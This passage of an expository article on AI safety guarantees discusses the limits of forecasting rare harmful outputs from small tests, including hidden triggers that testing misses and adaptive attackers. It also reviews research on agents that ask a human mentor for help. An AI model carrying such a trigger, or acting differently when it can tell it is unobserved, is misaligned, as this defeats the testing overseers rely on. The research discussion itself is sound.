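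The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because it has no stated probability of being too low. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but some services receive billions of prompts a day.

The weakest assumption is that the ten worst test prompts show what the rest of the tail looks like. If a model has a hidden trigger that occurs in one in ten million prompts and always causes harm, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

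The work also increases when a behaviour can take many forms. Instructions for making a chemical can be worded in many ways, so the researchers had to sample each prompt 100 or 500 times and check the responses. For an agent, each sample would be a complete run in an environment, and a harmful run could take even more forms.

### Asking for help

An agent can also reduce its risk by asking a person what to do when it's unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert. The program runs only once, in an environment that never restarts, whereas imitation bounds that don't grow with the horizon assume many independent trajectories.

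The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At every step, it considers the models with high enough weights, and a parameter $\alpha$ determines how many. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability $\theta$ is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

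Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and never takes the third on its own. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2 (author's own arithmetic).

The imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers. Including the steps at which the imitator asks, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's. When these bounds are multiplied over a whole run, an event the demonstrator would never cause still has zero probability. The only remaining risk is that the true model drops out of consideration. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this ever happening is at most $\alpha/w$,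 where $w$ is the true model's prior weight.

The guarantee is much weaker for events the demonstrator would occasionally cause. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, the argument above allows the probability to double at every step, or grow by a factor of about $10^{150}$ over 500 steps. Cohen and colleagues prove another bound that uses the imitator's declining rate of asking, but its constants are enormous. With two possible actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the bound is informative at 500 steps only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about $10^{-4{,}600{,}000}$ (author's own arithmetic).

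There is also a conflict between safety and the number of questions. The theorem limits the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over the imitator's whole life to

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller lowers the risk of losing the true model by a factor of ten but raises this limit by a factor of 1,000.

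In practice, the imitator may ask much less often than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to demanding clients, with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 simulations. The theorem's limit for the same setting is about $10^{50}$ questions (author's own arithmetic).

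Unlike the statistical tests, this guarantee allows the inputs to change in any way, as long as the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. An attacker who could tell when the imitator was acting alone would break this condition. The guarantee also assumes that the list contains an exact model of the demonstrator, which is even harder to satisfy, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings. A computer can easily keep a weight for each of half a million simple models, but not for every neural network that might describe a person.

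In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set the agent the goal of maximizing the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible because a new situation may hold a danger that the agent's experience doesn't reveal. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, their algorithm comes to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, while the share of steps at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

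*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach. The agent asks for help when the current state is far from the relevant states it has asked about before. The analysis lets an adversary choose the environment. Applying this to a language agent would require a definition of "far" that treats a harmless web page and the same page with a hidden instruction as different states.

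These guarantees are relative to the agent's mentor, so they can't make the agent safer than the mentor. Suppose an agent asks for help five times per episode and never makes a catastrophic choice on its own. If one in every 10,000 of the mentor's answers is catastrophic, an average of up to 500 in every million episodes will still fail (author's arithmetic).
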